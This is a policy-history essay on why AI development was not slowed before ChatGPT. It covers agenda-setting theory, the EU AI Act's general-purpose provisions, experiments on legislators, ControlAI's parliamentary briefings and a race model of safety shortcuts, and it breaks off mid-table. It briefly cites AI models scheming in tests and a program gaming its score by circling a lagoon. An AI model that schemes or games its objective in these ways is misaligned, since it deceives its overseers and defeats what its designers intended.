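In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how issues reach lawmakers. He divided policymaking into three streams that can move independently. In the problem stream, people persuade officials that some condition needs government action. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. The three come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an "often fleeting opportunity" to join them.

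Proposals usually have to exist before a policy window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that officials' attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon thought most problems need a push, such as a disaster or a powerful symbol. According to *During Disaster* (2021), Kingdon's definition of these focusing events was too loose for systematic study, so Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997. Birkland defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, to a particular place or group, and officials learn of it at about the same time as the public.

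Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill caused damage that anybody could see on television, and it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland says was because its effects were intangible and the debate was already polarised. An AI accident might therefore have changed little if its damage was hard to see.

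### What AI had in each stream

Policymakers had been warned about AI but had no victims to respond to. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020, recording the events, problems and solutions mentioned in each paragraph of about 2,300 pages. Nearly 96 per cent of the events were of kinds such as technical advances, victories at games and moves by foreign powers. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. The warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present".

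The most common "problem" in these documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. An agency that defines the problem this way will see a slowdown as making it worse.

Schiff coded the documents alone and left out congressional hearings, where Ted Cruz and Barbara Comstock both quoted Musk. The fear of losing control of AI reached some politicians, but it seldom appeared in the documents in which agencies decided what to do.

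Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona shows how much a death could change a policymaker's response. In July 2017 he told Musk that policymakers don't typically get in front of innovators. On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Eight days later Ducey suspended Uber's tests on the state's public roads. He had a death in his own state, a company to hold responsible and a permission he could withdraw, none of which he had when Musk warned him. Even so, Ducey stopped only one company's tests and did not respond to the accident by restricting AI research.

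In the policy stream, the safety organisations had not drafted a bill to slow AI before 2022. Such a bill would have needed to define the systems it covered, set a threshold and a penalty, and name an agency to enforce it. Schiff notes that proposals also have to look technically feasible and fit the values of the people who must adopt them. A limit on the computing power used in training might have looked feasible by 2018, but it would have had difficulty fitting the values of policymakers in Washington. If an alarming AI accident had opened a policy window in 2019, legislators would have turned to the bills already in circulation, most of which dealt with privacy, discrimination or self-driving cars.

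The politics stream was the weakest. Oil spills harmed fishermen and coastal towns, and unsafe drugs harmed patients and their families, so these groups had reason to organise. A slowdown was supposed to save everybody, including people not yet born, so no group had a special reason to organise for it. The few companies that would have lost money knew who they were. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, makes the related point about the period after ChatGPT that rules for technology that doesn't exist yet impose their costs at once, while the benefits come later and are unlikely to make anyone's life noticeably better in the near term.

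According to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, accepted after the boom had begun that people might be right to fear the most advanced models. But he said he could not legislate without knowing which danger or harm a law was meant to prevent.

### Three campaigns that got further

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Campaigners for the ban had evidence that was easy to understand. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time. That summer the American Civil Liberties Union spent $12.33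 to run photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's program, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots.

The campaigners also had the backing of an established civil-liberties organisation, and they were asking for something a city could do by itself. The ban required little change from San Francisco's police, who had stopped testing the technology in 2017. More than a dozen American cities had similar rules by 2022, although New Orleans loosened its ban that year. San Francisco's ban restricted the city's own use of facial recognition but did not slow research, since private companies were still free to develop and sell the technology.

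Campaigners against algorithmic discrimination could also point to victims, but they had to persuade a larger legislature, Congress. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program because it marked down applications containing the word "women's". The following April, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies check their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy, and risks to privacy and security. Neither the bill nor a revised version introduced in 2022 came to a vote. New York's city council did pass a law in 2021 that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

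The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch and other groups launched in 2013, wanted a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, and formal expert talks followed in 2017. By 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries in favour of a ban. But the Geneva talks require consensus, so any participant, including Russia and the United States, could block a treaty. There was still no treaty at the end of 2022.

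FLI took part in this campaign. In July 2015, six months after its open letter on safety research, it published another calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. FLI, which feared extinction from AI, was thus willing to publicly demand a ban when the target was a weapon.

| Cause | Harm before 2022 | Request | Organised support | Result by the end of 2022 |
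|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Documented errors; wrongful arrests by 2020 | Stop city agencies using it | Civil-liberties groups | Bans in more than a dozen US cities |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Biased hiring and advertising | Audits and impact assessments | Civil-rights groups; some members of Congress | A New York City law; no federal vote |
| Autonomous weapons | Mostly expected | A treaty | Humanitarian groups; about 30 states | Eight years of UN talks; no treaty |
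| Slowing AI to prevent extinction | None | No drafted measure | None beyond a few research groups | No legislation |

The weapons campaign counts against the view that legislators respond only to harm they can see, because almost all the harm it described lay in the future when the talks began. But the campaign had the advantage of an existing forum for limiting weapons, which diplomats had used in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before any army fielded them. Many of the campaigners had also worked on the 1997 treaty against landmines.

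Congress, too, has acted on a danger without victims. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90 per cent of the asteroids and comets near Earth that are at least 140 metres across. In 1994 astronomers had watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth, a focusing event in which nobody was hurt. Astronomers could calculate the risk to Earth from craters and orbits, the search was cheap, and no industry stood to lose from it. Advocates of monitoring AI could have made a similar proposal. Slowing AI development would have cost much more, and scientists had no accepted calculation of the risk from AI.

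### How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of 21 April 2021 was the most ambitious attempt of the period to regulate AI in law. It sorted systems by use, prohibiting a few practices, such as social scoring, and requiring assessments before sale for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing. The main requirement for chatbot makers was to disclose that people were talking to a machine. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, gives an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk.

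Each developer's duties depended on what its system was for. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to show that it met the rules. OpenAI's GPT-3 could rank applicants, write poems or answer medical questions, but it had no particular purpose, so the rules would largely not apply to OpenAI. According to minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission at first saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

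The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate laws, took up the gap that autumn. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a new Article 52a in November. As Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) explains, the article put general-purpose systems outside the Act unless somebody used them for a high-risk purpose, in which case the duties would fall on that user. Even this excited some people in effective altruism. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the movement's forum, says "For the first time ever regulating general AI is on the table".

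Critics wanted the original developers to carry more of the burden. In March 2022 the legal scholar Lilian Edwards objected to the Slovenian approach in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) quotes her as saying that the approach was clearly aimed at companies further down the chain.

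FLI went further and wrote legislative language. That May, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2022) gave recommendations article by article. In a later version, FLI proposed treating a system's developer as its legally responsible provider unless someone else had taken on that role under the Act (Future of Life Institute, 2022). It argued that the original developers, almost all of them large American or Chinese companies, were best placed to assess their own systems.

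France, which held the presidency next, proposed the decisive change on 13 May. The draft that the Council of the EU (2022) circulated added a section on general-purpose AI, which it defined as systems intended to perform widely applicable functions, such as recognising images, answering questions or translating. Developers of these systems would have to carry out their own assessments, under lighter rules than those for high-risk systems. Some governments welcomed this, while others wanted general-purpose systems left out altogether.

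The companies objected at once. Schyns quotes a paper sent to the Commission in July, in which Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency, which followed the French, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose systems. BSA, the software lobby, responded to the French proposal with *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, which several other industry associations signed. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, complained that the idea "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

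The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved a compromise on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. Although the final vote came after the release, the provisions on general-purpose AI were therefore written for the world before the boom. They appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022):

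- **Delayed requirements.** Developers of systems that people might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet adapted versions of the high-risk rules. The Commission would first consult, assess the impact and write the details, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force.
- **Self-assessment.** Developers would check their own compliance, keep technical documents for ten years and give information to companies that built on their systems.
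- **An exemption.** A developer could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.
- **Freedom to do research.** The Act would not apply to "any research and development activity regarding AI systems", or to military AI.

OpenAI could have trained a model of any size under this text. Its duties would have begun only when it put the model on the European market, so they could slow development only indirectly, by making sales more expensive. The provisions belong at step 3, regulation, on the scale of requests.

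Accounts of who won this contest differ. Schyns thought postponing the details was a victory for the large technology companies. NEWS.am, summarising an article in *Politico*, reported that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts, that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it, and that most people considered it effective in Brussels. Both accounts can be right, since FLI succeeded in getting general-purpose AI into the Act and the companies largely succeeded in keeping their immediate duties few. FLI's influence on the French presidency is harder to establish, because its recommendations came out in the same month as the French draft and other critics were pressing for similar changes.

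This episode both supports and limits the theory. General-purpose AI had not caused a disaster by November 2022, yet 27 governments agreed to include it in a law. They probably would not have started a law for that purpose. The AI Act was already moving because of worries about discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products, and people who feared more advanced systems could add a few articles to it. In Kingdon's terms, FLI had a proposal ready for a policy window that those other worries had opened. No comparable bill was moving in Washington.

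### Safety against ethics

People who reported visible harms from AI often regarded those who forecast extinction as a nuisance. Kate Crawford, a researcher who studies AI's social effects, argued in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from discrimination already happening. Later critics added that the distraction suited the industry, because a company could appear responsible by talking about controlling a future superintelligence without taking on any duties for the products it was already selling. They also objected that the fears of wealthy technologists, who had described the future danger, counted for more than those of the victims of faulty software, who were often poor or black.

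Gebru became the best-known member of the ethics camp after she left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper warned about biased training data, energy use and text that sounds meaningful although the program doesn't understand it. It did not warn of machines taking over, so safety advocates and ethics researchers could worry about the same models for almost unrelated reasons.

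Safety advocates replied that attention to AI could grow, because an official who takes one danger seriously may become more receptive to another. They also saw common causes behind present and future harms. A hiring program that learns to reject women because past managers did and a superintelligence that pursues a badly specified goal both fail to do what their designers intended. Testing, outside inspection and legal responsibility for developers could help with both. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge critics of racing language, urged the two groups to stop treating near-term and long-term concerns as rivals. The safety camp's least diplomatic argument was that extinction would be so much worse than any present harm that it deserved attention even if it was unlikely.

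Schiff's count offers some evidence against the charge of distraction. Of the 63 federal documents, 41 mentioned fairness and bias and 25 mentioned human or civil rights, while prominent warnings about superintelligence barely appeared. Concern about extinction could not have crowded out discrimination in these documents. Economic ambition did overshadow ethics. Innovation was the leading theme in 40 documents, compared with 12 for ethics, and officials often valued trust and fairness because they would help AI spread.

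Two political scientists, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, later tested the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The study measured ordinary people's reactions to a few headlines, so it can't show whether years of such talk shifted research money or changed which experts officials invited.

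In at least one case, ethics researchers removed the long-term concern, after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its passage on superintelligence. The division among experts also made it easier for officials to wait, since they could cite one group against the other.

The two camps did agree on general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute released a brief that opposed exempting such systems from the AI Act. Gebru was among those who led it, and the Mozilla Foundation counted 57 people and organisations that had joined them. FLI had been asking for much the same since the previous spring, though the brief emphasised present harms. The agreement covered responsibility for products but not slowing research. A joint campaign to slow research would have required ethics researchers to adopt a goal that many of them associated with science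 fiction.

### Legislators without advisers

A legislature without scientific advice has to rely more on harm it can see, because it can't easily judge a forecast. Congress once had a body for judging forecasts, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The OTA studied new technologies for both parties and explained the options without recommending one. Artificial intelligence was one of four case studies in a 1985 OTA report on information technology research.

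After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they cut House committee staff by about a third and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had cost roughly $20 million a year. The office closed in September 1995. Members of Congress then depended more on agencies, think tanks and lobbyists, several of which stood to benefit from more AI.

The Office of Technology Assessment might have helped in 2016 by explaining what would follow if the surveys of AI researchers were right, or which milestones should trigger which rules. It could also have told members of Congress whether regulating computing power was workable. The small safety organisations did little of this analysis.

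Yet other legislatures kept such advisers and did not slow AI either. The British Parliament, the European Parliament and the German Bundestag all had technology assessment offices throughout the 2010s. Congress regained some capacity through its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which published an assessment of AI in March 2018. The assessment focused on cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, where AI was already in use or close to it. Advisers answer legislators' questions, and before the boom few legislators were asking how to slow AI down.

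## Whether lawmakers would have acted if asked

People who blame the advocates for the lack of a slowdown and people who blame the politics disagree mainly about whether lawmakers would have acted if asked. Before the boom, no organisation brought a legislature a drafted measure to slow AI out of fear of human extinction. MIRI apparently expected a refusal, and Governor Ducey's answer to Musk gave it some reason to.

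No experiment has tested a request for a slowdown. But two researchers have randomly varied the messages about AI they sent to legislators, and others polled officials and the public before ChatGPT. Since 2024, the British campaign group ControlAI has also asked individual lawmakers to sign a statement about extinction. The experiment has the best design, but it measured a very small response. Signing ControlAI's statement is closer to political action, though the campaign had no comparison group.

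### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Daniel Schiff, who found few traces of the superintelligence warnings in federal documents, ran the experiment with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices across every U.S. state legislature (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They sent six versions of the message at random, each with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

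Some versions told a story, for example about the growing competition between the United States and China, or about the arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition program had misidentified. Others offered expert information and fact sheets. The control versions gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two forms, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics.

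Because the messages were assigned at random, the groups of offices should have been alike on average in party, workload and interest in AI. Any sizeable difference in their responses therefore came from the message. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, and registration for and attendance at the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, which they treat as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, a story would have brought in 17 more.

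Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Legislators responded more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI.

These results slightly weaken two of the explanations for the advocates' failure. If legislators responded only to visible victims, the stories should have clearly outperformed the fact sheets. If they cared only about winning a race, the messages about competition should have outperformed those about ethics. But state legislators don't oversee the military, so members of Congress might have responded differently.

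None of the messages mentioned extinction or asked anybody to slow AI. Even getting an email opened is hard. In the first summer of the coronavirus pandemic, a research group sent five science emails to about 3,000 state legislators who worked on health and family issues, and 46 per cent of them never opened one, according to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?*

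Clicking a link in an email takes a few seconds and commits a legislator to nothing, and some may click to learn what to oppose. A legislator who votes for a slowdown has to accept a specific bill, defend it to constituents who might lose jobs or investment, and resist the companies that would lose money. The bill then needs majorities in committee and on the floor, and usually a governor's signature. An email that brings a third more people to a webinar therefore might not change any votes.

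Adam Zelizer's experiments measured something closer to voting. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he says he worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, randomly assigning the information they received. He then looked at whether they changed their positions. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer concludes that staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion all help legislators decide what positions to take.

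This gives some support to the view that advocates should have approached more lawmakers. But Zelizer's bills were already on the agenda and he came from a caucus inside the legislature, while an advocate warning about superintelligence in 2016 would have had neither advantage.

### What local officials wanted

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and townships twice with the same questions. The first survey, in spring 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's release, reached 524 officials. The second, a year later, reached 504.

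| Agree that "AI should be regulated by the government" | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

A majority of these officials therefore accepted regulation before the boom, but they were less sure that AI was dangerous. In 2022, 37 per cent expected its overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be positive and 35 per cent expected it to be negative. A year later, 22 per cent expected a positive effect and 55 per cent a negative one.

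The two survey waves had different respondents, so they can't show that any individual changed their mind. They also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in the same year. But the rise in support for regulation was large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it. In the raw figures, support rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, though that difference could be due to chance.

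Agreeing that the government should regulate AI is very different from wanting to slow it. Hatz and her colleagues also asked about 15 specific policies, showing each official five of them. Across both waves, 80 per cent supported stricter data privacy rules and 72 per cent supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The 72 per cent figure probably describes opinion before ChatGPT too, since support for specific policies did not change significantly between the waves.

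The list of policies did not include slowing AI development. The closest it came to prohibiting AI was a ban on police use of facial recognition, which more officials opposed than supported. They seem to have preferred making products safe to banning them, even when a technology was known to have harmed people.

Fifty-seven per cent of the local officials also thought their government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them. Uninformed officials might be easy to persuade, but they might also follow their party's line or wait for the federal government to act. Members of Congress have more staff and hear from more lobbyists, so their answers could have differed in either direction.

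### What the public wanted

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov conducted in June 2018. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so people close to the advocates were collecting this evidence four years before the boom.

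GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41 per cent of respondents supported developing AI, 22 per cent opposed it, 28 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent didn't know. Before answering, respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, drawn from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. These examples may have made AI seem more harmless than a description of superintelligence would have.

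In a separate question, 82 per cent agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, and 6 per cent disagreed. In the European survey from which Zhang and Dafoe took the question, 88 per cent agreed. Such agreement is weak evidence of demand for a slowdown, because someone who wants AI as soon as possible can also want it managed carefully. An advocate could still have quoted the 82 per cent figure to a legislator.

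The public did not share the advocates' sense of priority. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about 15 global risks over the next ten years, respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging. The survey also described 13 problems that AI might cause, including a failure of critical systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents thought this failure was less likely than most of the other problems to affect large numbers of people, and rated it slightly less important than privacy or cyberattacks.

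Yet 12 per cent expected machines able to do nearly all human work to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21 per cent expected them to be bad on balance. GovAI suggests that people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the damage to be more than ten years away. Based on these results, Dafoe warned in MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it* that "there isn't currently a consensus in favor of developing advanced AI".

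Opposition to AI existed before anyone organised it. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll cited by GovAI, 31 per cent of Americans opposed continuing AI research and 51 per cent supported it. That minority was large enough to support a campaign, but a politician who wanted to speak for it would have had to contend with low confidence in government. Only 26 per cent of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, while 41 per cent had that much confidence in technology companies.

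Public opinion stayed mildly favourable until the boom. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a weekly survey of Americans from 2020 through 2022, which used a scale from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). In 82 weeks, the average never fell below the midpoint of 4. People can support AI's development and still want it to go more slowly, but none of these surveys included a question about whether the pace was too fast.

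Stronger public worry about AI might not have drawn policymakers' attention. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) finds that the American public influenced policymakers' attention to AI only when discussing its economic side, and had no special role in drawing attention to ethics.

### What ControlAI asked for

ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. In September 2024 it began briefing members of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and asking them to support a three-part statement. The first part says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and growth, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".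 The third calls on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The signatories mention extinction, but they ask for regulation (step 3 on the scale of requests) rather than a slowdown, and they remind a government of a promise it had already made. ControlAI moved on to arguing for a ban on superintelligence only as its supporters became more familiar with the subject.

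Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many were peers, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures. One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support the statement publicly.

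García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to lawmakers in person and 14 to their staff alone. Members of the Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent and devolved lawmakers 22 per cent. The campaign had passed 100 supporters in December 2025.

Before ControlAI's campaign started, staff and MPs who saw the draft statement told the group that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." They knew Parliament well, but they were wrong. Advocates who predicted before 2022 that politicians would dismiss talk of extinction were making the same sort of judgement, usually with less knowledge of politicians.

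Some lawmakers also wanted to know what they could do with the warning. One interrupted García Martínez's explanation to say that they could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez then began mentioning practical next steps earlier in meetings, which suggests that politicians' indifference before the boom came partly from how people asked.

### An assessment by sympathisers

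In 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in the UK Parliament, split almost evenly between its two houses. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work. Of the lawmakers who met ControlAI and did not already support it, about 48.5 per cent signed.

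The post is not fully independent of ControlAI. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. They disclose this and say ControlAI was able to comment on a draft. Their figures come largely from ControlAI.

They judge its recruitment to be the fastest in the group or close to it. Their figures allow a rough comparison with the three campaigns below.

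| Campaign and year of launch | Aim | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | Binding rules on powerful AI | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | A climate and nature bill | 246 lawmakers | 5½ years | 45 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | A referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Big Ask, 2005 | A climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 118 |

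The ranking depends on what one counts. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask recruited only members of the Commons, and ControlAI's total includes only 46 or so of those, or about 35 a year. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, also lowers ControlAI's overall rate to about 75 a year. In ControlAI's favour, the public already knew about the other campaigns' subjects when those campaigns began, and the MPs behind the Big Ask signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little.

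The Big Ask campaign shows how much more it takes to get a law passed. Friends of the Earth, which ran it, had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008.

ControlAI mostly recruits backbenchers, who cannot commit the government. In the British government's disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared.

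### Why the briefings can't be read back to 2016

A success rate of a third or a half applies only to lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI first approached those with an interest in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction, and those who accepted were probably more curious or more worried than those who never answered. About 9 per cent of British parliamentarians signed, including some who did so without a meeting. The share of ordinary members who would sign if briefed is probably between 9 and 50 per cent.

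The number of supporters is fairly reliable because outsiders can check the names on a public statement, but they can't easily check how many meetings failed or what lawmakers thought they were supporting. There was also no comparison group of similar lawmakers whom ControlAI had not contacted, so nobody can tell how many would have reached the same view by reading the news. García Martínez herself attributes some of the interest to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

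Recruitment became easier over time. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and lawmakers began introducing their colleagues only after 40 or 50 had joined. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two is consistent with that, though AI was also improving and appearing in the news more often. An advocate in 2016 would have had to find the first supporters, when recruitment was hardest.

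The briefings also relied heavily on evidence that appeared after ChatGPT. García Martínez shows lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the list of signatories, which includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner lacks the authority to make it convincing. She also uses newspaper articles, a 2024 study of scheming by AI models, and a poll that ControlAI conducted with YouGov.

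| What ControlAI could show or mention | Nearest equivalent in 2016 | Nearest equivalent in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists and company heads warning of extinction | FLI's 2015 letter, which asked for research | The same letter; a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in a survey of researchers |
| A chatbot that many lawmakers had used | AlphaGo's victory at Go | GPT-3, familiar mainly to software developers |
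| AI models that schemed in tests | A program that circled a lagoon for points | Similar cases of badly specified goals |
| 87% of Britons in favour of proof of safety before release | No comparable poll | 82% of Americans in favour of careful management |
| A British government promise of binding rules | None | None in Britain; a draft EU law based on uses |

The 2016 column would have persuaded fewer people. Even with all the later evidence, García Martínez met people who weren't impressed. One staff member told her ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and a parliamentarian assumed a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

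Britain is also an imperfect stand-in for the United States, where most of the leading developers were. ControlAI had begun work there too, and in about nine months its staff had met 18 members of Congress and people from more than 90 congressional offices, but the number of meetings doesn't show how many of those people agreed with it.

### A direct request in 2016 or 2021

A bill to limit the pace of AI research would almost certainly have failed in Congress in 2016. Even two years later, the public thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, and majorities in the surveys of officials wanted rules for AI systems in use rather than less research. A well-prepared campaign might still have found a few members willing to acknowledge the risk of extinction in public. Those members could not have slowed AI by themselves, but later advocates would have had some support to build on. lgonza and a co-author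 report that when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

In 2021, federal policymakers were set on competing with China, so Congress was probably even less likely to pass a slowdown than in 2016. The states were more promising. State legislators responded to ethics as readily as to competition, and a few months later most local officials wanted government to regulate AI. California had already endorsed the Asilomar principles, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all headquartered there.

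A modest state bill, such as one requiring developers to report their largest training runs, could plausibly have found sponsors in 2021 and might have passed. A cap on those runs would have been much harder to pass, and no survey had shown support for it. The evidence therefore favours blaming politics for the lack of a slowdown, but blaming advocates for the lack of a smaller binding rule that could have been a step towards one.

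Advocates expected lawmakers to refuse, but they could easily have tested this. In 2021 two academics and a think tank reached every state legislature by email. Adding a version of the message about losing control of AI, with a link to a draft bill, could have shown how many offices wanted to know more.

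## Whether AI could have been slowed: race models and other technologies

Even if a legislature had agreed to slow AI, it might have failed, because developers abroad could have carried on and developers at home would have had reason to cheat. The best-known mathematical version of this argument, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), came from the advocates' own circle. It models a race among teams that can each gain speed by giving up safety.

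### The race model

The model has five quantities:

- ***n*** is the number of teams.
- ***c*** is a team's capability, or skill at building AI, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- **µ** is the importance of skill. When µ is low, teams differ little in skill, so shortcuts decide the race.
- ***s*** is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- ***e*** is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

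The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In one case of the model, two teams are bitter rivals (*e* = 1), µ = 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If both are completely safe, each has a 50 per cent chance of building a working AI, and there is no risk of disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, and its chance of winning with a working AI is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54 per cent. This is an improvement, so the other team cuts its safety too. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would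 lower a team's chance of success from 25 per cent to about 24. The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's chance of success is half what it was when both were completely safe.

The general rule comes from comparing the gain and loss from a tiny cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. It also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that is more than 1, the rule gives complete safety.

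Information makes the two rivals more dangerous. If each team knows only its own skill, it sets its safety at half that skill. The winner's skill averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third. If everyone knows everyone's skill, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can afford a safety level of only 0.3, because a rival that dropped all precautions would overtake a more careful leader. The average lead is one-third, so the risk is again two-thirds. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

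| Teams | Enmity | Importance of skill | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
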